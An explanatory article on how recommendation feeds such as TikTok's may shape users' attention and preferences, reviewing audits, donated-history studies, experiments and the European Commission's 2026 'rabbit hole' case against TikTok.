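# How recommendation feeds, AI companions and targeted political advertising shape attention and preference

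## What it means to shape attention or preference

Recommendation feeds, AI companions and targeted political advertising all use software to choose what each person sees or reads next. A recommender system chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond, and a feed is the stream of posts or videos it produces. Amazon ran the first widely known recommender system in the late 1990s to suggest purchases. Social media platforms adopted the method in the 2010s, and it gradually displaced the chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts a user follows, newest first. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker built it for that. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide which small groups or individuals receive which political message.

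Critics say that feeds turn a passing interest into a fixation, that people come to rely on chatbots as their main source of support, and that ads targeted with personal data changed what voters think. In each case, they allege that a system changed something in a person's mind, but what it changed differs.

### Attention, preference and attitude

Attention is what a person spends time looking at or thinking about. Preference is what a person wants or ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". A reflective preference is one the person still endorses after thinking about it. An attitude is an opinion about a policy, candidate, group or event.

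A person's attention, desires, reflective preferences and beliefs can easily change separately. A driver who slows down to stare at a crash gives it her full attention without wanting more crashes. A man who watches an hour of cooking videos every night may stop wanting to cook meat, yet watch for just as long. Someone who resolves to quit smoking changes her reflective preference that day, but her craving after dinner is as strong as ever. A voter can come to think a new tax is unfair and still read the same news and want the same party to win.

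Engagement means measured responses such as watch time, clicks, replies and return visits. It differs from all of the above, though platforms use it as a stand-in for what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may please the guest, but the guest may have been hoping the chips would go away.

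Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability *q* that this self still wants more. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean a happier user. If *p* is above zero, a platform can't tell from longer sessions alone whether *q* or *p* rose. This is true even though the platform in the model aims only to improve the user's welfare. Counting only the forward-looking self's wants as real is debatable, since some people do want an evening of mindless entertainment, but the platform would still be unable to tell from session length which self kept the user there.

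There is some evidence of the split outside the model. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 participants that compared recommenders built for people's actual preferences with ones built for their ideal preferences. The recommenders built for ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and more satisfied with how they had spent their time. A reflective preference may also not exist until somebody prompts the reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats preferences in new situations as forming while a person thinks, rather than as already there to be extracted.

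### How a feed chooses the next video

Suppose a woman named Mara watches three dieting videos to the end on Monday. By Friday, her feed has shown her forty more.

The machinery that gets her there is simple in outline. X (2026) describes it for its own "For You" feed, and the steps are roughly these:

1. The software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from elsewhere that a similarity search matches to her past engagement. It drops duplicates, posts she has already seen and accounts she has blocked.
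2. A model estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering and pressing "not interested".
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability of the action). Likes and shares carry positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones.
4. It sorts the candidates by score, after marking down repeated posts by one author, and shows the top of the list.
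5. The user's response joins her history, and step 2 starts from the longer history next time.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time and that TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. He writes that platforms nearly always predict a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts.

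In this example, a full watch has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a "not interested" −20. On Sunday the model predicts a 10% chance that Mara will watch a dieting video to the end, a 1% chance that she will like it and a 0.5% chance that she will mark it "not interested". The video's score is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.05. A guitar lesson, at 15%, 2% and 0.5%, scores 0.15 and ranks higher. After Monday's three full watches, the dieting figures rise to 30%, 2% and 0.5% and the score to 0.30, so dieting videos rank above guitar lessons whenever both are candidates. The formula has no term for whether Mara wants to diet or whether she is glad on Friday that she watched.

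The loop also narrows the data it learns from. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, point out that a missing click may only mean that the user never saw the item. A week of dieting videos gives the software plenty of data about Mara's interest in dieting and almost none about her interest in guitars. That week also teaches Mara little about her other tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) proposes that people learn their own tastes from varied experience, and that concentrated experience can leave mistaken beliefs about those tastes in place. Platforms counter this by deliberately mixing in unfamiliar material, and TikTok does so more than most.

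Recommendation systems also predict engagement much less accurately than their reputation suggests. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. A user shown forty videos may therefore watch far fewer.

### Shaping as a difference

A system shapes a person's attention, preferences or attitudes when it causes them to differ from what they would have been without the system. If Y₁ is the strength of Mara's wish to diet on Friday, after the forty videos, and Y₀ is the strength it would have had that Friday without them, then the shaping is Y₁ − Y₀. This is different from the change since Monday, which could also include the effects of other events, such as a call from her doctor on Wednesday.

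If Y₁ and Y₀ are equal and she would have gone looking for diet advice anyway, the feed met a want she already had and saved her the search. Her attention may still have shifted, for example if she planned to spend one evening on the subject and spent four.

"Without the system" could mean no app at all, a chronological feed, or the same feed with different weights, and the size of the effect depends on the choice. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use two baselines. One is the preferences a user started with, and the other is the preferences she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random. They value the items she chose by her present preferences and again by the baseline ones, then add up the differences. A large total means that she likes what she is consuming but would not have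 cared for it under the baseline preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one trained only on the immediate response. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the same recommenders' choices scored −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. With a penalty for moving users away from the baselines, the long-run recommender scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the initial preferences. The simulation was set up so that shifting people's preferences would be rewarded, so the figures show how one could detect shaping and why a system might start doing it, but not how often real feeds do it.

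"Shaping" in this sense is a neutral term that also covers what a good cookery teacher does. Whether a particular case is manipulation is a separate question.

### Found, fed or created

There are three ways to read Mara's week. The feed may have found an interest that she already had, fed a weak one until it was strong, or created one where there was none. They differ in how strong her interest is at different moments:

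| Reading | Before Monday | Friday, with the forty videos | Friday, had they not appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | strong | strong | strong |
| Fed | weak | strong | weak |
| Created | none | strong | none |

The middle column is the same in every row, and everybody can see it. It appears in the platform's logs, and Mara would report it if someone asked her on Friday what she is interested in. To separate "found" from the other two, a researcher needs the last column, which requires comparable people who had the forty videos withheld from their feeds. Telling "fed" from "created" requires a measurement from before the first video, such as old searches, library loans or a questionnaire she filled in the month before.

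Two things complicate the table. The feed may have chosen the first three videos too, as a trial of something new, so a fair test of "created" would have to withhold them as well. A person can also have a taste she has never had a chance to notice, and her record would look just like that of someone whose taste the feed created. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised field experiment, has some bearing on this problem.

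### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of these claims start with testimony. If Mara says that she never thought about her weight until that Monday, her account is good evidence of what the week was like and that such weeks happen. But she can't observe how that Friday would have gone otherwise, and people tend to remember causes as neater than they were. Insiders can testify to what a company built and what it knew. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked revealed that Facebook's formula had once weighted a reshare at thirty times a like.

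Courts can take testimony under oath, allow cross-examination and compel the release of documents, so their findings are strong evidence of what the parties did. When courts rule on causation, they decide only for particular parties, and in civil cases they usually ask whether the claim is more likely than not to be true. A verdict that a product harmed one girl does not estimate its effect on the average user, and a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided.

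A survey of a representative sample can show how common an experience is. It can also show a mismatch between what a feed selects and what users prefer, which logs don't show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. But if heavy viewers of dieting videos are unhappier with their bodies, a single survey can't show whether the viewing or the unhappiness came first.

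People are also poor judges of their own motives. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, but it had almost no relation to what they chose. The effort a task required had the strongest relation (a correlation of about 0.6), though participants rated it only moderately important. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI agent. This seems to conflict with *Recommended Selves* (2026), which argues that behaviour cannot reveal which of their own wants people endorse, so a recommender would have to ask them. Both can be right, since predicting a choice is easier than finding out whether the person endorses it, but asking people is not a sure way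 to learn what they endorse.

Researchers can also study feeds without human participants. In an audit with automated accounts, one account plays three dieting videos, another plays three guitar lessons, and the researcher counts what each feed shows next. This isolates the software's response to behaviour. But an automated account has no preferences to shape, and one that plays every dieting video to the end may be shown more of them than a person who gets bored and swipes.

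Donated viewing histories let researchers study real users. Mara can request her records from the platform and give them to a research team, which can then check whether she was searching for diets in the spring and whether the feed's recommendations changed before or after her viewing did. Donors are volunteers, so they may not be typical users, and the files usually cover one platform. The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it doesn't show what Mara would have watched without the feed.

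Randomised experiments can measure how recommendations affect preferences on average. If chance alone decides who gets a set of forty videos, the two groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a later difference beyond what luck would produce is the effect of the videos. Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments of this kind in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating that a recommender displayed. Changing the displayed rating by one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale, even for programmes they had just watched. Lists of recommendations without a displayed rating had no discernible effect, which suggests that the displayed rating caused the shift, rather than the recommendation itself. Few of the experiments tested whether the shift lasted beyond the session.

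An experiment's result can depend on how long it runs. Narayanan notes that Facebook found sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Experiments are also less reliable when people influence one another, because the untreated group then picks up part of the effect. And a small average effect could mean that the videos influenced everyone slightly, or that they had no effect on nearly everyone but came to dominate the lives of a few.

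Reports of such results often use three terms. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points but a 50% increase. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves the average by a tenth of that spread. In a comparison by assigned group, researchers count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who ignored the instructions, because people who comply may differ from those who don't.

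## How a feed can turn an interest into a fixation

A fixation is a lasting concentration on one subject that crowds out others and that the person finds hard to leave. Suppose Mara's feed showed her forty dieting videos in one week. She has a fixation if, in June, she still spends most of her free time on dieting, has stopped playing the guitar, and has twice tried and failed to drop the subject. If she could drop it whenever she liked and is glad of the time she spends on it, she is an enthusiast, even if she has stopped playing the guitar.

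Compulsive use means using a service more than one wants to and failing to cut down, whatever the content. A man who scrolls through football, recipes and dogs until two in the morning because he can't stop is using his app compulsively, but he isn't fixated on anything. Someone with a fixation on dieting might delete the app and keep up the fixation with books and a kitchen scale. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classed 27% of its survey participants as highly likely to be addicted to TikTok, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them were fixated on one subject.

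A narrow feed is different again, because "narrow" describes the videos rather than the viewer. Nine-tenths of the videos in Mara's feed could be about dieting even if they bore her and she swipes past them. Most of the research measures feeds, which are much easier to observe than fixations.

The popular name for the route from an interest to a fixation is the "rabbit hole". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a typical version in November 2026, which Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes: each scroll or like brings more of the same, until users are in holes "they cannot easily escape from". Spelled out, the claim needs four premises:

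1. The feed reacts to small signals, such as a few extra seconds spent on a video.
2. It then narrows, so that one subject takes up a larger share of what it shows.
3. It narrows further than the user would choose.
4. The user's own interest in the subject grows as a result.

Automated accounts can test how quickly a feed reacts and how much it narrows, but only studies of people can test whether interest grows. A feed can react quickly and narrow a lot without increasing a person's interest, because it may be giving an enthusiast exactly what she already wants.

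### Small signals

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. According to *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), the newspaper found that watch time alone strongly affected the feed, and that accounts that lingered on videos about depression often went on to receive long runs of them.

Later studies disagreed about which signal matters most. A 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman found that following an account had the most influence, then liking, and Vombatkere and colleagues also found that likes and follows mattered most. More recent research ranks watch time first. TikTok keeps changing its software, so each finding may have been right when it was published. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits reproduce poorly and that their findings soon go out of date, so the results from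 2021 and 2022 are best treated as descriptions of TikTok at that time.

A newer audit, *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), tested small signals more directly, using 30 new TikTok accounts run from US internet addresses during the first week of January 2026. On the first day, each account made two searches that either expressed distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") or asked for help ("depression help"), and watched seven videos after each search for 10 to 15 seconds each. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the "For You" feed, TikTok's main page, while a language model classified each video by whether it concerned mental health. Ten accounts stayed 25 seconds longer on the mental-health videos, ten stayed longer on everything else, and ten watched every video for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked or followed anything.

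Accounts that lingered on mental-health videos for 25 seconds got feeds with about 45% mental-health videos, or 18 a day. Accounts that skipped them got 11–13%, or four or five a day, and accounts that treated every video alike got 16–20%. The wording of the first day's searches barely affected the totals.

Jamie and colleagues also infer that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, because accounts that avoided mental-health videos never stopped receiving them. The study can't establish this, since every account made the searches and it didn't measure how many such videos a new account would have received without searching.

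Clear signals of interest can change a feed within an evening. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 automated accounts between June and August 2024, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. When a video matched, the account liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. It skipped other videos after 5–10% of their length. The share of matching videos started to climb after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for the two together. Most accounts reached that point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. Hardly anyone responds this consistently, so a real user's feed would probably take longer to adapt.

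One like seems to do very little to change the feed of a long-time TikTok user. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected viewing histories from 100 volunteers and used a video-reading AI model to measure how much any two videos differed in content. Two gaming videos were 28 units apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart. Across more than 83,000 likes, the ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units *further* from the liked video than the ten before it. The gap was smaller with 50 or 100 videos on each side, but it did not reverse.

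This is compatible with the audits, because the software has almost nothing else to go on with a new account, whereas one like adds little to the average donor's history of 39,000 different videos. The comparison could also miss a slower effect, since 100 videos is less than a third of the roughly 332 that these donors watched each day. The premise about small signals is therefore well supported for new accounts that repeatedly linger on a subject, but the evidence is much weaker for single actions by established users.

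### Narrowing

In Baumann and colleagues' audit of TikTok, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food accounts were about food. Both shares were well above the rate at which the same subject appeared for accounts with the other interest. The researchers could not compare these accounts with ones that had no interest, because TikTok removed the ones they tried to run.

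Even in the most strongly narrowed feeds, roughly a third of the videos were about other subjects. The narrowing also looked more like a single shift to a higher rate of gaming videos than a continuing escalation. The chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67% after a video about something else, so one more gaming video hardly changed what came next. Jamie and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with the share of mental-health videos rising for several days and then levelling off. Neither audit ran for more than about a week per account, so a slower drift could have gone undetected.

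Baumann and colleagues also found that the more matching videos an account was shown, the fewer new hashtags appeared in its feed (the correlation was −0.92 for gaming). Some of this effect is almost automatic, because gaming videos tend to share gaming hashtags.

Histories donated by real users show less narrowing. Vombatkere and colleagues estimated from 347 histories that TikTok drew on a user's known interests for 30–50% of the first thousand videos it recommended. Their criteria were loose, and under some of them a video counted as matching a user's interests if it shared one hashtag with something the user had liked.

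Masood and colleagues sorted 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters by content and measured how users divided their viewing time among them. On a typical day, a user spent about half of that time on five clusters, although the feed offered videos from about 52. The next day, about four of those five had changed. Over six months, the top five clusters took up only about a fifth of the time. Someone might binge make-up tutorials on Tuesday and street interviews on Wednesday, but watch a wide range of videos over six months.

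That is good evidence against the idea that TikTok steadily narrows the typical feed, but it is weaker evidence about fixation, because the clusters track the form of a video as much as its subject. One cluster is for people talking to the camera while cooking, and another is for people talking into microphones. Mara could watch a dieter cook, a dieter give an interview and a dieter review protein bars, and the analysis could count these as three different interests. An average over 100 volunteers would also hide a handful of people whose feeds had narrowed to one subject.

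*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) compared about a million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The people with eating disorders got 146% more appearance-related videos, 335% more dieting videos, 142% more exercise videos and 4,343% more videos that the researchers classed as toxic eating-disorder content. The last figure is a multiple of about 44, which is possible only if such videos made up less than about 2.3% of what the comparison group saw. It doesn't mean that the people with eating disorders saw little else.

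Meta's own researchers found a smaller gap on Instagram, according to an internal document that Reuters reported in October 2025. They surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled the posts the app had shown them over three months. Posts that Meta called "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of those shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of those shown to the others.

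In both comparisons, vulnerable people's feeds differed from other people's. Neither comparison shows whether the distress or the feed came first, a limit Meta's researchers acknowledged.

The content of a narrowed feed also matters. Among the accounts in Jamie and colleagues' audit that lingered on mental-health videos, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful material, and those that had expressed distress got the reverse. The largest categories of potentially harmful material were relentlessly cheerful advice and encouragement to diagnose oneself, while videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat rarer. The language model that sorted the videos was only moderately reliable at identifying harmful ones, scoring 65% on a standard accuracy measure against a human's labels.

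Younger users may not get a safer feed. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) describes an experiment in which TikTok, YouTube and Instagram showed harmful content sooner and more often to accounts registered to 13-year-olds than to older users' accounts. But another 2025 audit, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found nearly identical rates of harmful content for youth and adult accounts on TikTok.

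### Narrower than the user would choose

If Mara watches dieting videos and her feed fills with them, she may be getting what she would have picked herself. Anyone who claims the feed narrowed too far has to compare what it shows her with her own choices.

Early audits of YouTube couldn't compare its recommendations with users' own preferences. Researchers started automated accounts on particular channels, such as known radical ones, and had them follow the recommendations from there. Some of these studies found that the recommendations led away from reliable sources and towards extreme material. But the automated accounts had no preferences, and few people use YouTube by clicking on whatever comes next.

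Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to separate the effect of recommendations from people's own choices. They took the viewing histories of real people and had several automated accounts replay the first part of each one, so that YouTube would treat them all as that person. One account then watched what the person had actually watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. The difference between them estimates what the recommendations added or subtracted.

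On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan channels. In a second experiment, accounts with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 moderate videos, while the homepage recommendations changed more slowly.

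On average, people's own choices of political videos on YouTube were narrower than the recommendations, so the premise fails there. That finding can't be applied directly to Mara, because a YouTube viewer often searches for a video or picks one from a page, while a TikTok user mostly takes what comes next. Lingering on videos about one's weight also differs from wanting partisan news, since a person may linger with no wish to see more. In an experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people felt better off with recommendations built on their ideal preferences, which suggests that what people watch can be a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection.

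For videos about mood and body image, the evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, 43% of whom reported that TikTok had served them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The patients may not have known, however, which of their pauses the software had counted as a sign of interest. Some people also have good reasons to want a feed like this. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in the UK with experience of disordered eating for *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, and note that TikTok can make people with such illnesses feel less alone.

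The avoidant accounts in Jamie and colleagues' audit skipped every mental-health video they recognised and still got four or five a day. A person who did that would presumably prefer none. But each account had to watch a video for about seven seconds before it could classify it, and TikTok may have counted those seconds as mild interest.

Ordinary users seem to like a bit more variety than they get. In Masood and colleagues' study, 68 people browsed TikTok for ten minutes and rated the session. The less it resembled their own history, the higher they rated its content, though the relationship was small. In another part, 34 online participants each had one session in which the researchers secretly hid 30% of the recommended videos at random. Their average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. The researchers speculate that TikTok may deliberately space similar videos apart, and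 that hiding some of them disturbed that spacing. If so, TikTok has a commercial reason not to narrow a feed too much, because people get bored. That reason would be weakest for someone who doesn't get bored, such as a person with an eating disorder who keeps watching videos about food.

### A growing interest

On whether interest grows, the donated histories offer some hints, and they point in different directions.

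In Masood and colleagues' data, most people's favourite subjects changed from one day to the next, though one might expect them to last if watching a subject reliably strengthened the appetite for it. But people tended to like or share a video after a run of similar ones. The run could have increased their interest in the subject, which would be a small, short-lived case of the growth that the rabbit-hole argument needs. TikTok could also switch to new material after a like, making the videos before it look similar by comparison. Or the feed may have found something they already enjoyed. The data can't show which of these explanations is right.

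Experiments on people come closer, though they measure harm more often than interest. *#ForYou?* (2024) assigned young women to watch a few minutes of either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos. Body satisfaction fell most among those who saw the pro-anorexia videos, which is evidence that such material can quickly harm viewers. The experiment doesn't show that they wanted more of it afterwards or were still preoccupied a month later, and researchers rather than a feed chose the videos. Such experiments are also unusual. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the research, found that studies of this material most often code the content of the videos themselves.

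A proper test would turn off the narrowing for a random group of users and follow everybody for months. TikTok may already have roughly this kind of data. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal company review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok assigned the group at random, comparing its members with other users would show how the changes affected viewing. Adding surveys could also show how they affected people's interests and moods. Nasca's death alone can't show whether the changes work, because nobody knows what would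 have happened to him with them in place.

Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. At her inquest in London in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". According to evidence at the inquest, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, some 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had supplied some of the material without her asking for it, and that what she viewed had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

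The coroner reached this finding carefully after hearing sworn evidence, and it supports the claim that a feed can show harmful material to a vulnerable child who has not requested it. It is weaker evidence about where her interest in the material came from, because the coroner did not have to decide whether the feeds had created, strengthened or followed that interest. The 2,100 posts were about 13% of those she responded to, not of everything Instagram showed her.

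### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case rests on Article 34, which requires TikTok to diligently assess the risks its service creates, and Article 35, which requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

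The Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, and that this repetition can harm mental health, above all in minors and vulnerable adults. Martin's report adds self-harm to these subjects. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* summarises the possible effects, including more sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem, and worsening of existing eating disorders and mental illnesses.

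Officials told reporters that they had deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, in which people film their meals. One such video is harmless to most viewers, but the officials objected to chains of hundreds or thousands. TikTok therefore can't resolve the complaint by deleting bad videos, and the Commission is asking it to change how the feed chooses videos.

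The Commission also says that TikTok's measures to diversify recommendations don't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while because the software gives more weight to viewing time. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

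Officials said that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They have understandably kept their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this prevents outside researchers from checking how the Commission chose the videos, what it compared them with, or how often an ordinary user would meet such a chain. Independent work is consistent with some of the findings. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says that they closely match two Amnesty International studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which the feed drew children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty isn't neutral, because it campaigns for changes to the platform's design, but Jamie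 and colleagues' audit also found that engaging with such videos quickly brings more.

TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Researchers could test the claim about control by having a few hundred people press "not interested" on one subject and counting how often it comes back over the following month.

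"Preliminary" means that the Commission has set out its objections but has not yet decided the case. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. The Commission may then decide that TikTok broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Cases can also end with binding commitments from the company. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) notes that an advertising part of the same investigation, which began in February 2024, ended this way in December 2025. In a case against Meta over how users report illegal content, the Commission issued preliminary findings in October 2025 and made Meta's commitments binding thirteen months later, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram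 moderation* reports. News coverage up to 2 December 2026 reported no further step in the rabbit-hole case.

Even a final decision against TikTok would not settle all of the rabbit-hole argument. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly and did too little about it, but not that the feed increased anyone's interest in dieting or sadness, or how many people this happened to. Its complaint about the "not interested" button is relevant to whether the feed narrows further than users would choose, and if the Commission publishes the tests behind that complaint, they would add to the thin evidence on the question. A separate preliminary finding in February 2026, on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, concerns compulsive use.

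## Discovering a taste and creating one

Suppose Mara played 10 dieting videos in the first week of March and 20 in the second. Her wish to diet may not have changed. If the feed showed her 20 such videos the first week and 40 the second, and she watched half of them each time, her viewing doubled while her taste stayed the same. Even a rise in the share she watches wouldn't prove that her taste had changed, because the software may have become better at picking the dieting videos she likes.

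People can also discover their own tastes, like someone who hears a steel guitar for the first time and loves it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* shows how easily discovering a taste can be mistaken for creating one. If the things a consumer tries are too alike, her evaluations in the model can shift and contradict one another, which researchers often take as a sign that people construct their preferences. In the model, she learns most by trying one product at a time.

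To show that a feed created a taste, researchers would have to offer the same selection later to people who had been shown the videos and to comparable people who hadn't. If the first group still chooses more such videos months later, its taste has probably grown. It is harder to rule out that people only discovered a taste they already had, but their first reactions are a clue. Someone who loves the steel guitar at the first hearing probably had the taste already. This is less clear for someone who was bored by the first ten videos but loved the fortieth.

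### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late. Luo, Yao and Zhang report the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform altered the feeds of a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a small bonus to the score of any reminder video. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so nobody got more than one boosted video. The average feed contained about 400 videos a day. Luo, Yao and Zhang compared 100,000 users whose feeds were altered with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the users with altered feeds received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

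The campaign backfired. That week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and overall use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. For those who received one because of the bonus, the estimated rise equals 93% of average late-night use. But people awake to see a reminder probably already used the app more than average at night, so their use rose by a smaller proportion.

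The effects also outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week afterward and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Overall use stayed up by a little under 1% for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think that the software had discovered a demand it had been missing. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Before the campaign, the software underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and showed them few. With few on show, there were few responses that could correct the estimate.
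2. The bonus pushed a celebrity video into the feed, and some of these users responded to it.
3. Their responses were new data, and strong enough to change the software's recommendations.
4. After the bonus ended, the feed continued to show more videos of related kinds. These suited the users better, so they watched more.

In their mathematical model, θ is the strength of a user's taste for celebrity videos and λ is how prominently the feed shows them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The match between user and feed is 1 − (θ − λ)², and viewing rises with the match. In one example, θ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, so the match is 0.84. If the software raises λ to 0.85, the match rises to 0.9975. If viewing is proportional to the match, the user watches about 19% more, even though the user's taste is still 0.9.

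The contents of the feeds fit this account fairly well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the treated group than in the other group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger and for sports 1.3% larger, while the share for books was 2.4% smaller. These differences are small. Games made up about 4% of the feed, so their gain was roughly 0.15 percentage points. The subjects that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. There was no detectable effect on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, or on people who never opened the app at night during the campaign.

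### Could the campaign have created a taste?

This question can't be answered with the model, which assumes that θ never changes. A rival explanation is that a friendly message from a famous comedian at 2 a.m. made some viewers fonder of celebrities, so θ rose. They then watched more, and the software adjusted their feeds to match. This explanation also predicts more viewing, an altered feed and an effect that outlasts the campaign.

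Luo, Yao and Zhang tested one version of this idea, that the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If they had, users should have become more likely to play the videos they were shown, especially those related to celebrities. Instead, users became more likely to play almost every kind of video, and the increase was no larger for subjects close to celebrity entertainment. This is good evidence that a new taste for celebrities was not the main cause. Luo, Yao and Zhang concede that they can't fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform as a whole. The lack of any effect on live broadcasts counts against this, though someone could grow fonder of short videos without wanting to watch live ones.

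Some results fit less well with the idea that viewers had a hidden demand for celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, a smaller gain than for games, anime or sports. If hidden demand were the explanation, the largest changes should appear among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

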